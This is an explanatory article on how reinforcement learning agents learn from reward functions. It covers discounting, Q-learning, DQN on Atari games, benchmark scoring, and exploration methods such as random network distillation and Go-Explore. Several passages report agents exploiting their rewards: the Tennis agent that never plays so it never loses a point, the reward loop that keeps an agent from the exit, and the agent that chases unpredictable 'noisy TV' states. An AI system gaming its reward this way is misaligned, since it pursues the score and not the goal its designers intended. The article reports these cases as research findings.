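# How reinforcement learning agents learn goals from reward functions, from Atari to Minecraft diamonds

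## What does it mean to give an agent a goal through a reward?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves at a task by trial and error. The program, called an agent, acts in an environment such as a video game, a board game or a simulated robot body. After each action it receives a number, called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward in future. Nobody tells the agent which action is right. In *Learning to Play*, Plaat (2026) identifies two recent landmarks in the field. In 2013 a neural network learned to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen. In March 2016 the Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest human players, by four games to one. Experts had thought even grandmaster-level play was at least ten years away.

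The goal comes in through the reward function, the rule that produces the number. For chess it can be as short as 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the idea as specifying "what the agent should want" while leaving open how it should behave. "Want" is a loose word here. A designer writes a scoring rule, and training favours behaviour that scores well under it. The chess rule above contains nothing about openings or the worth of a queen, so anything of that kind has to come out of the training. (Whether every goal fits into such a rule is a separate argument.)

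### Writing the strategy, or copying an expert

For decades programmers mostly wrote the strategy themselves. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had what Plaat calls a search-evaluation architecture, in which one function looked ahead through possible moves and another scored each resulting position. People built knowledge of chess into programs like this by hand. The approach works as long as somebody can write down what a good position looks like. In Go that proved very hard, and programs stayed around strong amateur level for years.

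A program can also learn by imitating experts. Given enough records of their play, supervised learning (training on examples that come with the correct answer) produces a program that predicts what an expert would have done. But according to *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), such an agent may act irrationally in situations the human examples don't cover or where the humans played badly. An agent that learns from reward isn't limited by human examples in this way.

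Using a reward also means that the designer only has to recognise success, not know how to achieve it. The agent has to work that out by trial and error. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says this takes millions of iterations, for policies that animals acquire quickly with the help of innate knowledge and parents. The same survey treats "learning" in this field as mainly a kind of computation, which is a good reason not to read too much into the word.

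### States, returns and values

At each time step, the agent gets an observation and picks an action, and the environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward. The state is everything about the situation that affects what can happen next. An observation may show all of the state or only part of it. *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* (Murphy, 2024) gives the example of a maze, where the same view of a door could come from many places, so a good agent needs some memory of where it has been. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, often given as a probability for each one. An episode is one complete run, such as a single game.

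Training aims at more than the next reward. It aims at the return, the sum of all the rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + γ³rₜ₊₃ + …

Here rₜ is the reward for the action at step t, and the discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. The terms after the first add up to γ times the return from the next step, so Gₜ = rₜ + γGₜ₊₁, an equation that much of the theory depends on.

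The discount factor keeps the sum finite when an episode has no end, provided γ is below 1 and the rewards stay within bounds. It also gives the agent a reason to reach rewards sooner. In Murphy's example, with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and as 0.84 if it takes 17. One can also read 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction stops at the next step. With γ = 0.95, the horizon is then about 20 steps, or two seconds for an agent that acts ten times a second.

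Because both the environment and the policy may involve chance, the same state can lead to different returns. The value function averages over them: Vπ(s) is the return to expect from state s if the agent follows policy π from there on. For the best possible policy, the values satisfy the Bellman equation:

V∗(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ E V∗(s′) ]

In words, the value of a state is the reward for the best action a plus the discounted value of the next state s′, where E is the average over the possible next states. The quantity inside the brackets is the value of a single action, Q(s, a). An agent with correct Q values only has to pick the action with the largest one. Q-learning, the method behind the Atari agents, is named after these values.

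### A corridor, worked by hand

This example simplifies one of Murphy's. A corridor has three cells, numbered 1 to 3, and an exit beyond cell 3. The agent can step left or right, but if it steps left from cell 1, it hits a wall and stays where it is. Entering the exit gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Every other step gives a reward of 0, and γ is 0.9.

We start with a guess of 0 for every cell and apply the Bellman equation repeatedly. After the first pass, cell 3 is worth 1, because a step right collects the reward at once. After the second pass, cell 2 is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and after the third, cell 1 is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A fourth pass changes nothing. Moving right is best in every cell. From cell 2, for example, moving right is worth 0.9, while moving left wastes two steps and is worth 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729.

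The discount factor γ gives the agent a reason to hurry, since the reward function doesn't depend on how quickly it reaches the exit. With γ = 0, only the final step into the exit has any value, so an agent in cell 1 or 2 has no basis for choosing a move. With γ = 1, every move in every cell is worth 1 because the agent can always still reach the exit, so the values give it no reason to go there now rather than later. Murphy therefore treats γ as a design decision, like the reward.

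Suppose we add a loop, so that each step left from cell 1 leads back to cell 1 and gives a reward of 0.2. An agent that circles forever then collects 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.81 × 0.2 and so on, a geometric series with the sum 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2. This is more than 0.81. The table gives the value of each first move, assuming the agent plays as well as possible afterwards.

| Cell | Right, no loop | Left, no loop | Right, with loop | Left, with loop |
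|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.729 | 1.62 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.729 | 1.458 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.81 | 1 | 1.62 |

Even in cell 3, one step from the exit, the best policy is to turn round and walk back to the loop, so the agent never reaches the exit. This reward function makes leaving a worse choice than returning to the loop, even if the designer meant the exit to be the goal and the 0.2 to be encouragement along the way.

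No discount makes the exit better than the loop for an agent that starts in cell 1. That would require γ²(1 − γ) to be greater than 0.2, but its maximum is 4/27, about 0.148. Reducing the loop's reward does work. At γ = 0.9, the exit is the better choice if each circuit earns less than 0.081. If the episode instead stops after ten steps, and the agent can observe how many remain, the best policy from cell 1 is to circle seven times and then head for the exit with three steps left, collecting both rewards.

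### Learning without the map

The calculation above used a complete description of the corridor, but a learning agent usually starts without a description of its environment. Model-free methods never build one. They adjust the values, or the policy directly, based on what happened after each action. Model-based methods first learn to predict the next state and reward, then use those predictions to plan. Murphy argues for model-based methods because model-free methods may need a very large number of interactions, which matters when each one takes a lot of time or money. Ding adds that the learned model must be accurate and must run fast enough.

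Late rewards raise the problem of credit. A chess agent that loses on move 60 may have gone wrong on move 12, and a single −1 at the end does not single out the culprit. Temporal-difference learning deals with this by updating an estimate after every step:

V(s) ← V(s) + η [ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

The estimate for the state just left moves a fraction η of the way towards the sum of the reward and the discounted estimate for the state just entered. In the corridor without the loop, with η = 0.5 and all estimates starting at 0, the first walk from cell 1 to the exit raises only cell 3's estimate, to 0.5. The second walk raises cell 2 to 0.225 and cell 3 to 0.75, and the third gives cell 1 its first credit, about 0.1. The reward's effect spreads back only one cell per walk, which is very slow when there are thousands of cells.

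What an agent learns also depends on where it goes. Suppose the loop gives a reward of only 0.05, so that circling forever is worth 0.5 and the exit is the better choice. An agent that finds the loop first and always takes the action with the highest estimate will circle forever without finding the exit. So it has to explore (try actions that look worse) as well as exploit what it has found. A common method, ε-greedy, takes the best-looking action with probability 1 − ε and a random one otherwise. With ε = 0.1 and two actions, the agent takes the worse-looking one 5% of the time. If the estimates favour moving back towards the loop in all three cells, the chance of moving right three times in a row is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000.

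A table with one row per cell works for a corridor, but a game screen has far too many possible images to list. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network that computes values or action probabilities from the observation ("deep" means that the network has many layers). An adjustment made for one screen then carries over to similar ones, including screens the agent has never seen.

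### What people still specify

Researchers often describe such agents as learning from scratch, *tabula rasa*, or without human task specification. These phrases can mean that the network starts with random weights and trains without instructions, demonstrations or a hand-written strategy. But people still specify the task by choosing the reward, such as a reward of 1 for leaving the corridor.

DeepMind's papers on AlphaGo and its successors brought this argument into the open by describing superhuman play "without human examples or guidance". Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, called such claims overstated. *Leveling the Playing Field* (2019) supports him by pointing out that AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself, had no way to learn the rules of the game or the idea of searching a tree of moves. AlphaZero did train without human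 games, but it had human guidance, since people supplied the rules, the search procedure and the definition of a win.

Park, Margolis and Agrawal (2024), in *Automatic Environment Shaping is the Next Frontier in RL*, measured how much such choices matter for simulated robots. They removed one human design choice at a time, retrained, and tested every result in an environment with none of those choices. A humanoid trained with all of them scored 7,554. With a sparse reward, which is zero on almost every step, it scored 5,237. It scored 67 with an unshaped action space, where the network's outputs go straight to the motors as torques, and 0 with unprocessed observations. So for this robot, the choice of actions mattered far more than the detail of the reward.

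The results were different for a robot hand, which scored 38,777 with all the designers' choices in place, 21,530 with the unshaped actions, and 0 with either the sparse reward or the same starting position in every episode. The designers' choices do not always help. Training the hand towards one goal instead of many raised its score to 141,155, while the same change lowered a four-legged robot's score from −45 to −2,516. Park and colleagues conclude that most of the human effort in robotics goes into arranging the environment, with the learning algorithm often left at its default settings. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) similarly observes that the engineer designs an environment in which the robot can learn instead of hard-coding its behaviour.

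Software can do some of this work. *RDA* (2026) defines the task of automatically writing a reward function from a text or video instruction, and evaluates each candidate by how an agent trained on it behaves. A designer still has to state the intended behaviour, and the method still needs a score for how well the agent matches it.

These are the choices to look for in every system from here on:

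- The environment, including its rules or physics and the situations in which episodes begin.
- The reward function, together with the discount factor.
- The observations. *Automated Reinforcement Learning (AutoRL)* (2022) recalls that an early Atari agent received greyscale images, several frames at a time, because researchers had simplified the screen for it.
- The actions. A large set makes it much harder for an agent to begin learning, so researchers often trim it.
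- The length of an episode, and the events that end it early.
- The curriculum, meaning which tasks the agent trains on and in what order, whether people set it directly or write an algorithm that does.

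## How did one program learn dozens of Atari games from the screen and the score?

In 2013, researchers at the London company DeepMind combined Q-learning with a deep neural network and trained it on seven Atari games. They called the method the deep Q-network, or DQN, and by 2015 they had extended it to 49 games. They used the same learning code and settings for every game, but trained a separate network for each one, starting from random weights.

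### The Arcade Learning Environment

The agent played the games through a research platform, which Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) describe in *The Arcade Learning Environment*. They adapted an emulator of the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977, so that a program could play its games. The program receives the screen as an image and chooses one of 18 actions (nine joystick positions, each with or without the button). The reward is normally the change in score since the last frame, and an episode ends when the game does. The console ran at 60 frames per second, while the emulator can run at 6,000.

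Designers made these games to challenge human players, so they were a fairer test of algorithms than problems that researchers invent themselves. Bellemare and colleagues also proposed tuning an agent on a few games and then testing it on games it had never played. Their agents used simple linear formulas and mostly hand-designed descriptions of the screen. In 40 of 55 games, these agents did better than crude baselines such as random play or holding down one button.

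A game's score is not always a good measure of how well an agent plays. In Tennis, the best policy found was to do nothing, because an agent that doesn't play never loses a point. Some games needed a time limit because an agent could delay serving forever.

### From the screen to a choice of action

DQN simplifies the screen image before the network sees it. The console drew some objects only on alternate frames, so DQN first merges each frame with the one before, keeping the higher value for each pixel. It then discards the colour and shrinks the image to 84 × 84 pixels. The network receives the last four of these images together, since a single image does not show which way a ball is moving.

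The agent chooses an action on every fourth frame, and the emulator repeats that action on the frames in between, which gives 15 decisions per second. In the 2013 version, this skipping made the lasers in Space Invaders invisible because they blinked in time with the skipped frames. The researchers therefore used every third frame for that game, the only setting that differed between games. The 2015 version, which merges neighbouring frames, used every fourth frame for all games.

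The network starts with three convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. These feed a layer of 512 units, followed by one output for each action the game uses, between 4 and 18 depending on the game. With 18 actions, the network has about 1.7 million adjustable weights. Each output estimates Q, the return to expect after that action, so a single pass through the network gives a value for every action. The network has no built-in information about what each action does, such as which output moves the paddle left.

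During training, the agent follows the ε-greedy rule. At first ε is 1, so all actions are random. It falls steadily to 0.1 over the first million frames and stays there.

### One update, worked by hand

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in his 1989 thesis, needs four things from each step: the state s, the action a, the reward r and the next state s′. It moves the estimate for the action towards a target:

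y = r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ y − Q(s, a) ]

Suppose the current estimate is 0.4. The agent takes the action and receives a reward of 1, and the best action in the next state has an estimate of 2. With γ = 0.99, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 2 = 2.98, which is 2.58 above the current estimate. With a learning rate η of 0.1, the new estimate is 0.4 + 0.1 × 2.58 = 0.658. If the action had ended the game, there would be no next state, so the target would be 1 and the new estimate would be 0.46.

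That calculation is for a table, where each estimate has its own entry. A network has no separate entries to overwrite, so DQN defines a loss, the squared error (y − Q(s, a; θ))², where θ stands for all the weights. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss on a batch of 32 steps. When calculating these shifts, DQN treats any error above 1 as 1 and any error below −1 as −1, so the 2.58 above would count as 1.

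The target uses the best next action, whether or not the agent took it. This lets Q-learning estimate the value of playing well from steps the agent took at random or long ago with an older policy, an ability DQN depends on.

### Replay and the target network

TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from 1992, had already combined reinforcement learning with a neural network and reached the level of the best human players. But over the next 20 years, according to Parr's *DQN and Atari Games* (2025), attempts in other domains often produced bad policies or weights that grew without limit. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues give several causes in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015). Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so the network trains on the same situation over and over. A small change in the network's estimates can change what the agent does, and therefore the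 data it learns from. The targets the network is trained to match also depend on the same weights that training is changing.

Experience replay deals with the first two problems. The program stores the last million steps. After every four decisions, it draws 32 stored steps at random and updates the network on them, using each step about eight times on average. Without replay, an agent that prefers moving left would train mostly on what happens on the left side of the screen. If it then came to prefer moving right, its training data would shift abruptly to the right side.

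The target network deals with the third. In the example above, raising the estimate of 0.4 will usually raise the estimates for the next screen too, because the two screens look much the same. If the highest of those rises from 2 to 2.2, the target rises from 2.98 to 3.178, although the agent has received no new reward. The higher target can then raise the original estimate again, and the cycle can repeat. DQN therefore computes targets with an older copy of the network, which it replaces only once every 10,000 updates.

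Parr reproduces the scores that agents reached with and without these two parts:

| Game | Neither | Target network only | Replay only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 3 | 10 | 241 | 317 |
| Enduro | 29 | 142 | 831 | 1,006 |
| River Raid | 1,453 | 2,868 | 4,103 | 7,447 |
| Seaquest | 276 | 1,003 | 823 | 2,894 |
| Space Invaders | 302 | 373 | 826 | 1,089 |

Replay made the larger difference in four of the five games. In Seaquest, the target network alone did a little better than replay alone, and the two together did far better than either. These agents trained for a fifth as long as those in the main experiment. Each number is the best from repeated tests at three learning rates, so the numbers somewhat overstate typical performance.

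### The reward that DQN trained on

Scores run to a few dozen points in some Atari games and tens of thousands in others, and one learning rate can hardly suit both. So when training DQN, the researchers clipped the rewards, replacing every gain in score with +1 and every loss with −1. A target worth 10 points then gives the same reward as one worth 200, so the agent learns to score often, which may not produce the highest score. Mnih and colleagues acknowledge that clipping could hurt performance. They tested the agents on the unclipped score.

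They also changed the task by counting the loss of a life as the end of an episode during training, in games with several lives. Losing a life usually doesn't lower the score, but under this rule the agent expects no further reward after it, so it has a strong reason to stay alive.

The discount factor, γ, also affects how much the agent values later rewards. At 15 decisions per second, γ = 0.99 gives a horizon of about 100 decisions, or just under seven seconds. A reward half a minute away counts for about 1% of its value. In Seaquest, a submarine has to pick up swimmers and surface before its air runs out, so the player has to plan well beyond the next shot.

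### Seven games, then 49

In the first experiment, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on each of seven games for 10 million frames. They compared it with an expert human player who had spent about two hours on each game. DQN outscored the human in Breakout (168 points to 31), Enduro (470 to 368) and Pong (20 to −3). It scored far lower than the human in Seaquest (1,705 to 28,010) and Q*bert (1,952 to 18,900). The researchers attributed these low scores to the need for a strategy over long stretches of time.

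The 2015 experiment covered 49 games. The human was now a professional games tester, who practised each game for about two hours and then played around 20 episodes of up to five minutes, with the sound off. DQN beat the best earlier learning methods in 43 games. In 29 it reached the researchers' threshold for "human level", which was 75% on a scale where random play is 0% and the tester is 100%. In Breakout, the agent learned on its own to dig a tunnel at the side of the wall and send the ball through, so that it bounced around behind the wall and destroyed bricks. In Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are very rare, the agent scored 0.

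Each agent needed about 38 days of play per game to get there, more than 450 times the tester's two hours of practice. The paper also gives this total as 50 million frames, but the two figures agree only if one counts the skipped frames as well. *Human-Level Control without Server-Grade Hardware* (2021) gives the totals as 50 million decisions and 200 million emulator frames. It estimates that the training takes about nine hours of computer time per game with a 2016 graphics card and a faster version of the program.

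That replication reached the 75% threshold in 33 games, but scores for individual games differed widely between the two studies. The Frostbite score rose from 328 points to 2,607, and the Chopper Command score fell from 6,687 to 1,973. Both studies trained only one agent per game, so a score for a single game is weak evidence of how well the method works.

The researchers chose DQN's settings through informal trials on five games and kept them fixed for the other 44, which is good evidence that they did not fit the method to each game by hand. But what an agent learned in one game did not carry over to others, so an agent that had mastered Breakout was no better prepared for Pong than an untrained one. Parr adds that irrelevant graphics can cause strange behaviour, and that some of the solutions may be partly memorised.

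### What a human-normalised score hides

To compare games with different scales, researchers convert each score as follows:

100 × (agent − random) / (human − random)

In Breakout, random play scored 1.7, the tester 31.8 and DQN 401.2. DQN's score is therefore 100 × 399.5 / 30.1, or 1,327%. This means DQN's lead over random play was about 13 times the tester's lead, not that DQN was 13 times as skilled.

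DQN's normalized score depends heavily on the human tester's score. In Boxing, the 2015 tester scored only 4.3 and random play scored 0.1, so DQN's 71.8 points gave it a normalized score of 1,707%. Researchers now often use a different set of human scores. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists a human score of 12.1 for Boxing, which would lower DQN's normalized score to about 598%.

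Averaging scores across games can make them more misleading. In 2015, DQN barely improved on random play in four of these five games: Breakout 1,327%, Ms. Pac-Man 13%, Frostbite 6.2%, Private Eye 2.5% and Montezuma's Revenge 0%. Yet its mean score across the five is 270%, which would suggest it played far better than a human. The median is 6.2%. Bellemare and colleagues had warned about this problem in 2012, when a single game, Zaxxon, made one of their agents look far better on average than the rest. They recommended reporting medians, or a curve showing the share of games above each score.

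Many papers now report the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of all results and averages the rest. It is less sensitive to a game like Boxing, but it drops the games where an agent fails completely. An agent that passes 100% has not necessarily mastered a game. According to *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), some agents average over 10,000% and are still well short of human world records.

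### Rainbow and sticky actions

Researchers soon found faults in DQN that they could repair one at a time. One was that its target uses the highest estimated action value, which tends to be too high. Suppose two actions are both worth 1, and each estimate is independently off by 0.5, up or down with equal chance. The larger estimate is 1.5 three times out of four and 0.5 otherwise, so it averages 1.25. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) found that DQN overestimated action values, sometimes by a lot. The remedy, Double DQN, uses the current network to choose the next action and the target network to estimate that action's value.

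Another improvement changed which memories the program replays. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) favoured steps the program had more to learn from, and beat DQN's uniform sampling in 41 of 49 games. *Rainbow* (2017) combined six such extensions in one agent. Besides those two improvements, it estimates the value of a state separately from the advantage of each action, and it adds up the actual rewards from several steps before relying on an estimate. It also predicts the spread of possible returns and explores by adding random noise to the network's weights. Rainbow learned faster than any earlier agent on the Atari games and reached higher final scores. Later, Agent57 passed the human reference in all 57 games of the standard set, and MuZero combined learning with planning.

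Meanwhile, it was unclear what the scores measured. Atari games are deterministic, so the same actions always produce the same game, and an agent can do well by memorising a sequence. DQN's standard test varied the opening moments and added a 5% chance of a random action at each decision, but the agent still played every game from near its beginning. A harder test started the agent from positions that human players had reached. In Asterix, DQN scored 6,012 in the standard test but only 124.5 from the human positions, below the 164.5 scored by random play. Double DQN scored 5,285 from the same positions, so the weakness was not inherent in learning from the screen.

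*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) documented how much testing methods had come to differ. It also introduced sticky actions, which give the emulator a fixed chance at each frame, usually 25%, of ignoring the agent's new action and repeating the previous one. A memorised sequence of actions soon goes wrong, so the agent has to respond to what is on the screen.

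### Two hours of play

Training for 200 million frames is still a common test. Another, Atari 100k, limits the agent to 100,000 decisions in each of 26 games. That is 400,000 frames, or 1.85 hours of play, about as long as the human tester practised and 1/500 of what DQN had. The benchmark leaves out games that need difficult exploration or memory, and researchers often run it without sticky actions. *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* (2026) still uses four grey 84 × 84 images and clipped rewards, as DQN did.

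In July 2025, *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* named EfficientZero V2, which searches through possible futures before each move, the best performer. Dreamer, which learns inside a model of the game, also does well.

Descendants of DQN have scored close to agents that plan, without planning themselves. A 2023 agent called Bigger, Better, Faster (BBF) uses a network of about 39 million weights and updates it far more often per decision than DQN did. It periodically resets part of the network to avoid overfitting to so little data. In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) tried to improve BBF by adding weights. A single network of about 210 million weights did worse than the original, with an interquartile mean of 0.72 against 0.84, where 1 is the human level. Averaging the estimates of five networks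 of the original size raised the score to 0.96, but took about eight times the computation and beat the original in only 15 of the 26 games. To save computing time, they ran every agent with a quarter of the updates at which BBF performs best, so 0.96 is not a record.

Results still vary widely from game to game. *NASDAQ* (2026), which adds a learned model of the game's dynamics to Q-learning, reports 75 points in Boxing, 17 in Breakout and 1,183 in Alien. Measured against the human scores now in common use, these scores are about 624%, 53% and 14%.

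### Learning the update rule itself

People designed every update rule described so far, from the Q-learning target to Rainbow's additions. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) described an attempt to learn the whole rule from data, including what the agent should predict. Junhyuk Oh, Gregory Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind took this much further with DiscoRL, which they published in *Nature* in 2025.

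In DiscoRL, a population of agents plays many different games. Each agent outputs action probabilities and some predictions with no preset meaning. A second network, which serves as the update rule, uses the results of play to set targets for both. This network is itself trained so that agents learning from its targets collect more reward. People still define the reward in each game, but they no longer specify that the agent should estimate a Q value. According to Google DeepMind's *disco rl* page, the predictions that emerged carry information about future events, such as large rewards and how evenly the policy will spread probability across actions.

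The Disco57 version reached an interquartile mean of 13.86 on Atari, better than any rule designed by hand, according to a reader's *Paper Notes* (2026) on the article. The two-hour limit does not apply here, so this score is not comparable with the 0.96 above. Disco57 was developed on those same Atari games, so its results elsewhere are better evidence that the rule is general. It also worked in ProcGen, whose levels are randomly generated, in the survival game Crafter and in the dungeon game NetHack, none of which was used to develop it. A later version, Disco103, was developed on a more varied set of environments and performed better still.

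## How does an agent learn when reward is rare or absent?

DQN scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge because it hardly ever found a reward to learn from. The player guides an explorer through an underground pyramid full of traps. The first points come from a key in the first room. To reach it, the explorer has to climb down a ladder, cross by a rope, take another ladder to the floor, jump over a rolling skull and climb up to the key. Until the agent has done this, nothing in its training data shows that one action is better than another. Later rewards are hundreds of steps apart even for a player who makes no mistakes (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018, *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*).

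### Why random play fails

Suppose one action in three keeps the explorer alive and on course at each decision. The chance of choosing correctly 12 times in a row is then 1/3¹², or 1 in 531,441. The real route to the key takes more than 12 decisions, but many different sequences lead there, and reaching it by chance is about this rare. Burda and colleagues say that random play finds the key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once every few million.

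Doubling the length of the sequence squares the probability of success, so the chance of making 24 correct choices in a row is 1 in 282 billion. If every decision counts as the start of a new attempt, an agent that makes 15 decisions a second needs about ten hours on average to complete the sequence of 12 and nearly 600 years to complete the sequence of 24.

An agent can learn to find rewards one at a time. Once it has learned to fetch the key, it can explore from there, and ordinary methods reach about 2,500 points this way. But random actions disrupt the part of the route the agent already knows. Under the ε-greedy rule with ε = 0.1, the chance of getting through 100 decisions without a random one is about 1 in 38,000.

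### Counting visits

One remedy is an intrinsic reward, which the agent computes itself and adds to the reward from the game. If the environment has few enough states to list, the agent can count its visits N to each state and add a bonus of β/√N. With β = 0.05, the bonus is 0.05 on the first visit and 0.005 on the hundredth. As the bonus shrinks, the game's own reward has more influence on what the agent learns.

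Counting breaks down on screen images, because the agent rarely sees exactly the same image twice. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced the count with an estimate that carries over between similar screens. They trained a density model, which assigns a probability to each screen on the basis of those the agent has already seen. Let ρ be the probability of a screen just before the model learns from it, and ρ′ the probability just after. If the model simply counted, these would be N/n and (N + 1)/(n + 1), where n is the total number of screens so far. Solving the two equations for N gives the pseudo-count:

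N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

If the model's probability for a screen rises from 0.2 to 0.208, the pseudo-count N̂ is 0.2 × 0.792/0.008 = 19.8. If the probability doubles from 0.01 to 0.02, the pseudo-count is 0.98. A large proportional rise therefore indicates that the agent has seldom seen the screen. The bonus was 0.05/√(N̂ + 0.01), or 0.011 for the first screen and 0.050 for the second.

Bellemare and colleagues checked the estimate in Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road. The first time the chicken reached the far side, the pseudo-count for that event was almost zero. By the end of the trial, the chicken had reached the far side 1,285 times and stood at the start about 140,000 times. The pseudo-counts were only a fraction of these numbers, but the one for the start was still higher.

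In Montezuma's Revenge, a Double DQN agent with this bonus learned within 50 million frames to travel reliably through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level. One run consistently scored 6,600 points by 100 million frames. The bonus mattered less across the whole Atari collection, because in many games random actions lead to enough rewards. Adding it to A3C, a different learning algorithm, reduced the number of games in which the agent did little better than random play from 15 to 10 out of 60.

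### Random network distillation and the noisy TV

Methods based on counts are hard to run on many copies of a game at once. Another approach measures novelty by how badly a neural network predicts something. Researchers had already tried rewarding an agent whenever it failed to predict the next screen, but this has a flaw known as the "noisy TV" problem. Television static is unpredictable, so an agent that finds a TV showing it can collect the bonus for as long as it watches.

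Random network distillation (RND), the method of Burda and colleagues, avoids this by asking a question with a fixed answer. A target network f receives random weights, which never change. A second network, f̂, trains to reproduce the target's output from the same screen x. The bonus is its squared error:

i(x) = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The method works even though the target's output has no meaning. The second network makes small errors on screens like those it has trained on and larger errors on unfamiliar ones. Since the target always gives the same output for the same screen, chance events in the game do not make that output unpredictable.

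They trained the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that adjusts the policy in small steps, making actions more likely if they turned out better than expected and less likely if they turned out worse. Most runs used 1.97 billion frames, more than a year of play, with sticky actions. The table gives the average final scores, including those of an agent that received a bonus for failing to predict the next screen.

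| Game | RND | PPO, no bonus | Next-screen bonus | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitar | 3,906 | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,351 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 8,152 | 2,497 | 400 | 4,753 |
| Pitfall! | −3 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |
| Private Eye | 8,666 | 105 | 33 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 3,282 | 3,387 | 3,246 | 12,327 |
| Venture | 1,859 | 0 | 1,712 | 1,188 |

The noisy-TV problem arose on its own in the Montezuma's Revenge experiment. The agent that received a bonus for errors in predicting the next screen ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. Sticky actions made it impossible to predict whether one more step would take it through the doorway, so the bonus there never ran out.

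RND estimates a separate value for each of its two rewards and adds them, V = V_E + V_I, because a game over should affect them differently. V_I includes novelty rewards from after a game over, since otherwise the agent would avoid a risky jump into an unseen room. V_E includes the game's rewards only up to the game over, since otherwise the agent could collect a reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat. The two values can also have different discount factors. Raising the one for the game's score from 0.99 to 0.999 greatly improved the results, which makes sense when rewards are so far apart. A reward 300 steps away counts for 5% of its value at 0.99 and 74% at 0.999.

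The agent explored well even without the game's score as a reward. One run found 21 rooms, and four of five runs had a best score of 6,700 points. The points were a by-product of exploring, since the agent has to pick up keys to see new rooms. It didn't score consistently, because it had no incentive to repeat what had become familiar.

The bonus rewards unfamiliar experiences even when they aren't useful. Once an agent had collected the rewards it could reliably get, it often spent its time jumping back and forth over a skull or stepping on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that these experiences stay rare because they are hard to survive. The agent also failed to plan its use of keys, and it only occasionally finished the first level, which has four keys and six doors. Each key opens one door, and two doors block the way to the last room. The agent therefore has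 to save two keys by passing doors that would reward it immediately, and the bonus was too small to make that worthwhile.

### Never Give Up and Agent57

*Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) lists two weaknesses of RND. RND depends on suitable random weights for the target, and its bonus disappears as the second network learns to match the target everywhere. DeepMind's Never Give Up agent (2020) deals with the disappearing bonus by adding a memory that starts empty in each episode. The agent stores a short description of every situation it meets and receives a bonus of roughly 1/√n for the nth visit to similar situations in that episode. It multiplies this bonus by a factor from RND, between 1 and 5, that is higher for situations that are also rare across all of training.

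A separate network produces the descriptions. It learns by predicting from two consecutive screens which action the agent took between them, which encourages it to represent the things the agent controls and ignore flickering scenery. Never Give Up also learns a family of policies at once. Each trains on the game's reward plus β times the novelty bonus, with a different β for each policy. One has β = 0, so it trains only on the game's reward. The agent averaged 8,400 points in Pitfall!, where no earlier agent had scored above zero without demonstrations or hand-crafted features.

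Seeking novelty and valuing distant rewards help in some games and hurt in others. Agent57, which DeepMind published later in 2020, therefore adds a controller that chooses among the policies according to how many points each has recently earned. The policies differ in their discount factors as well as in β. Agent57 also uses separate networks to estimate the return from the game and the return from novelty. It was the first agent to pass the human baseline in all 57 games of the standard set. The game that took longest required nearly 80 billion frames, or about 42 years of play at 60 frames per second.

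### Go-Explore and the saved game

Adrien Ecoffet, Joost Huizinga and colleagues, then at Uber AI Labs, thought bonuses had a deeper problem. An agent might use up the bonus along one corridor, leave to explore another, and forget how to reach the end of the first. No bonus would remain to lead it back, even if unexplored rooms lay just beyond. If it tried to return anyway, the random actions it takes to explore would probably kill it on the way.

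Go-Explore first returns to a promising place, then explores from there. It shrinks each screen to a tiny grey image, so that similar screens fall into the same "cell". For each cell, it saves the state of the game and the route that led there. It then picks a cell, favouring those it has seldom visited, restores the saved game and takes random actions. It saves any new cells it finds, and replaces the route to an old cell when it finds a better one.

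If the agent in the example above saves its progress after the first 12 correct choices, it needs about half a million attempts for each stretch of 12, or roughly a million in total, instead of 282 billion.

In the 2019 preprint, the agent averaged more than 43,000 points in Montezuma's Revenge, about five times RND's score. Defining the cells by the explorer's position, the room and the keys he held raised the average above 650,000. The best score was close to 18 million, above the human world record.

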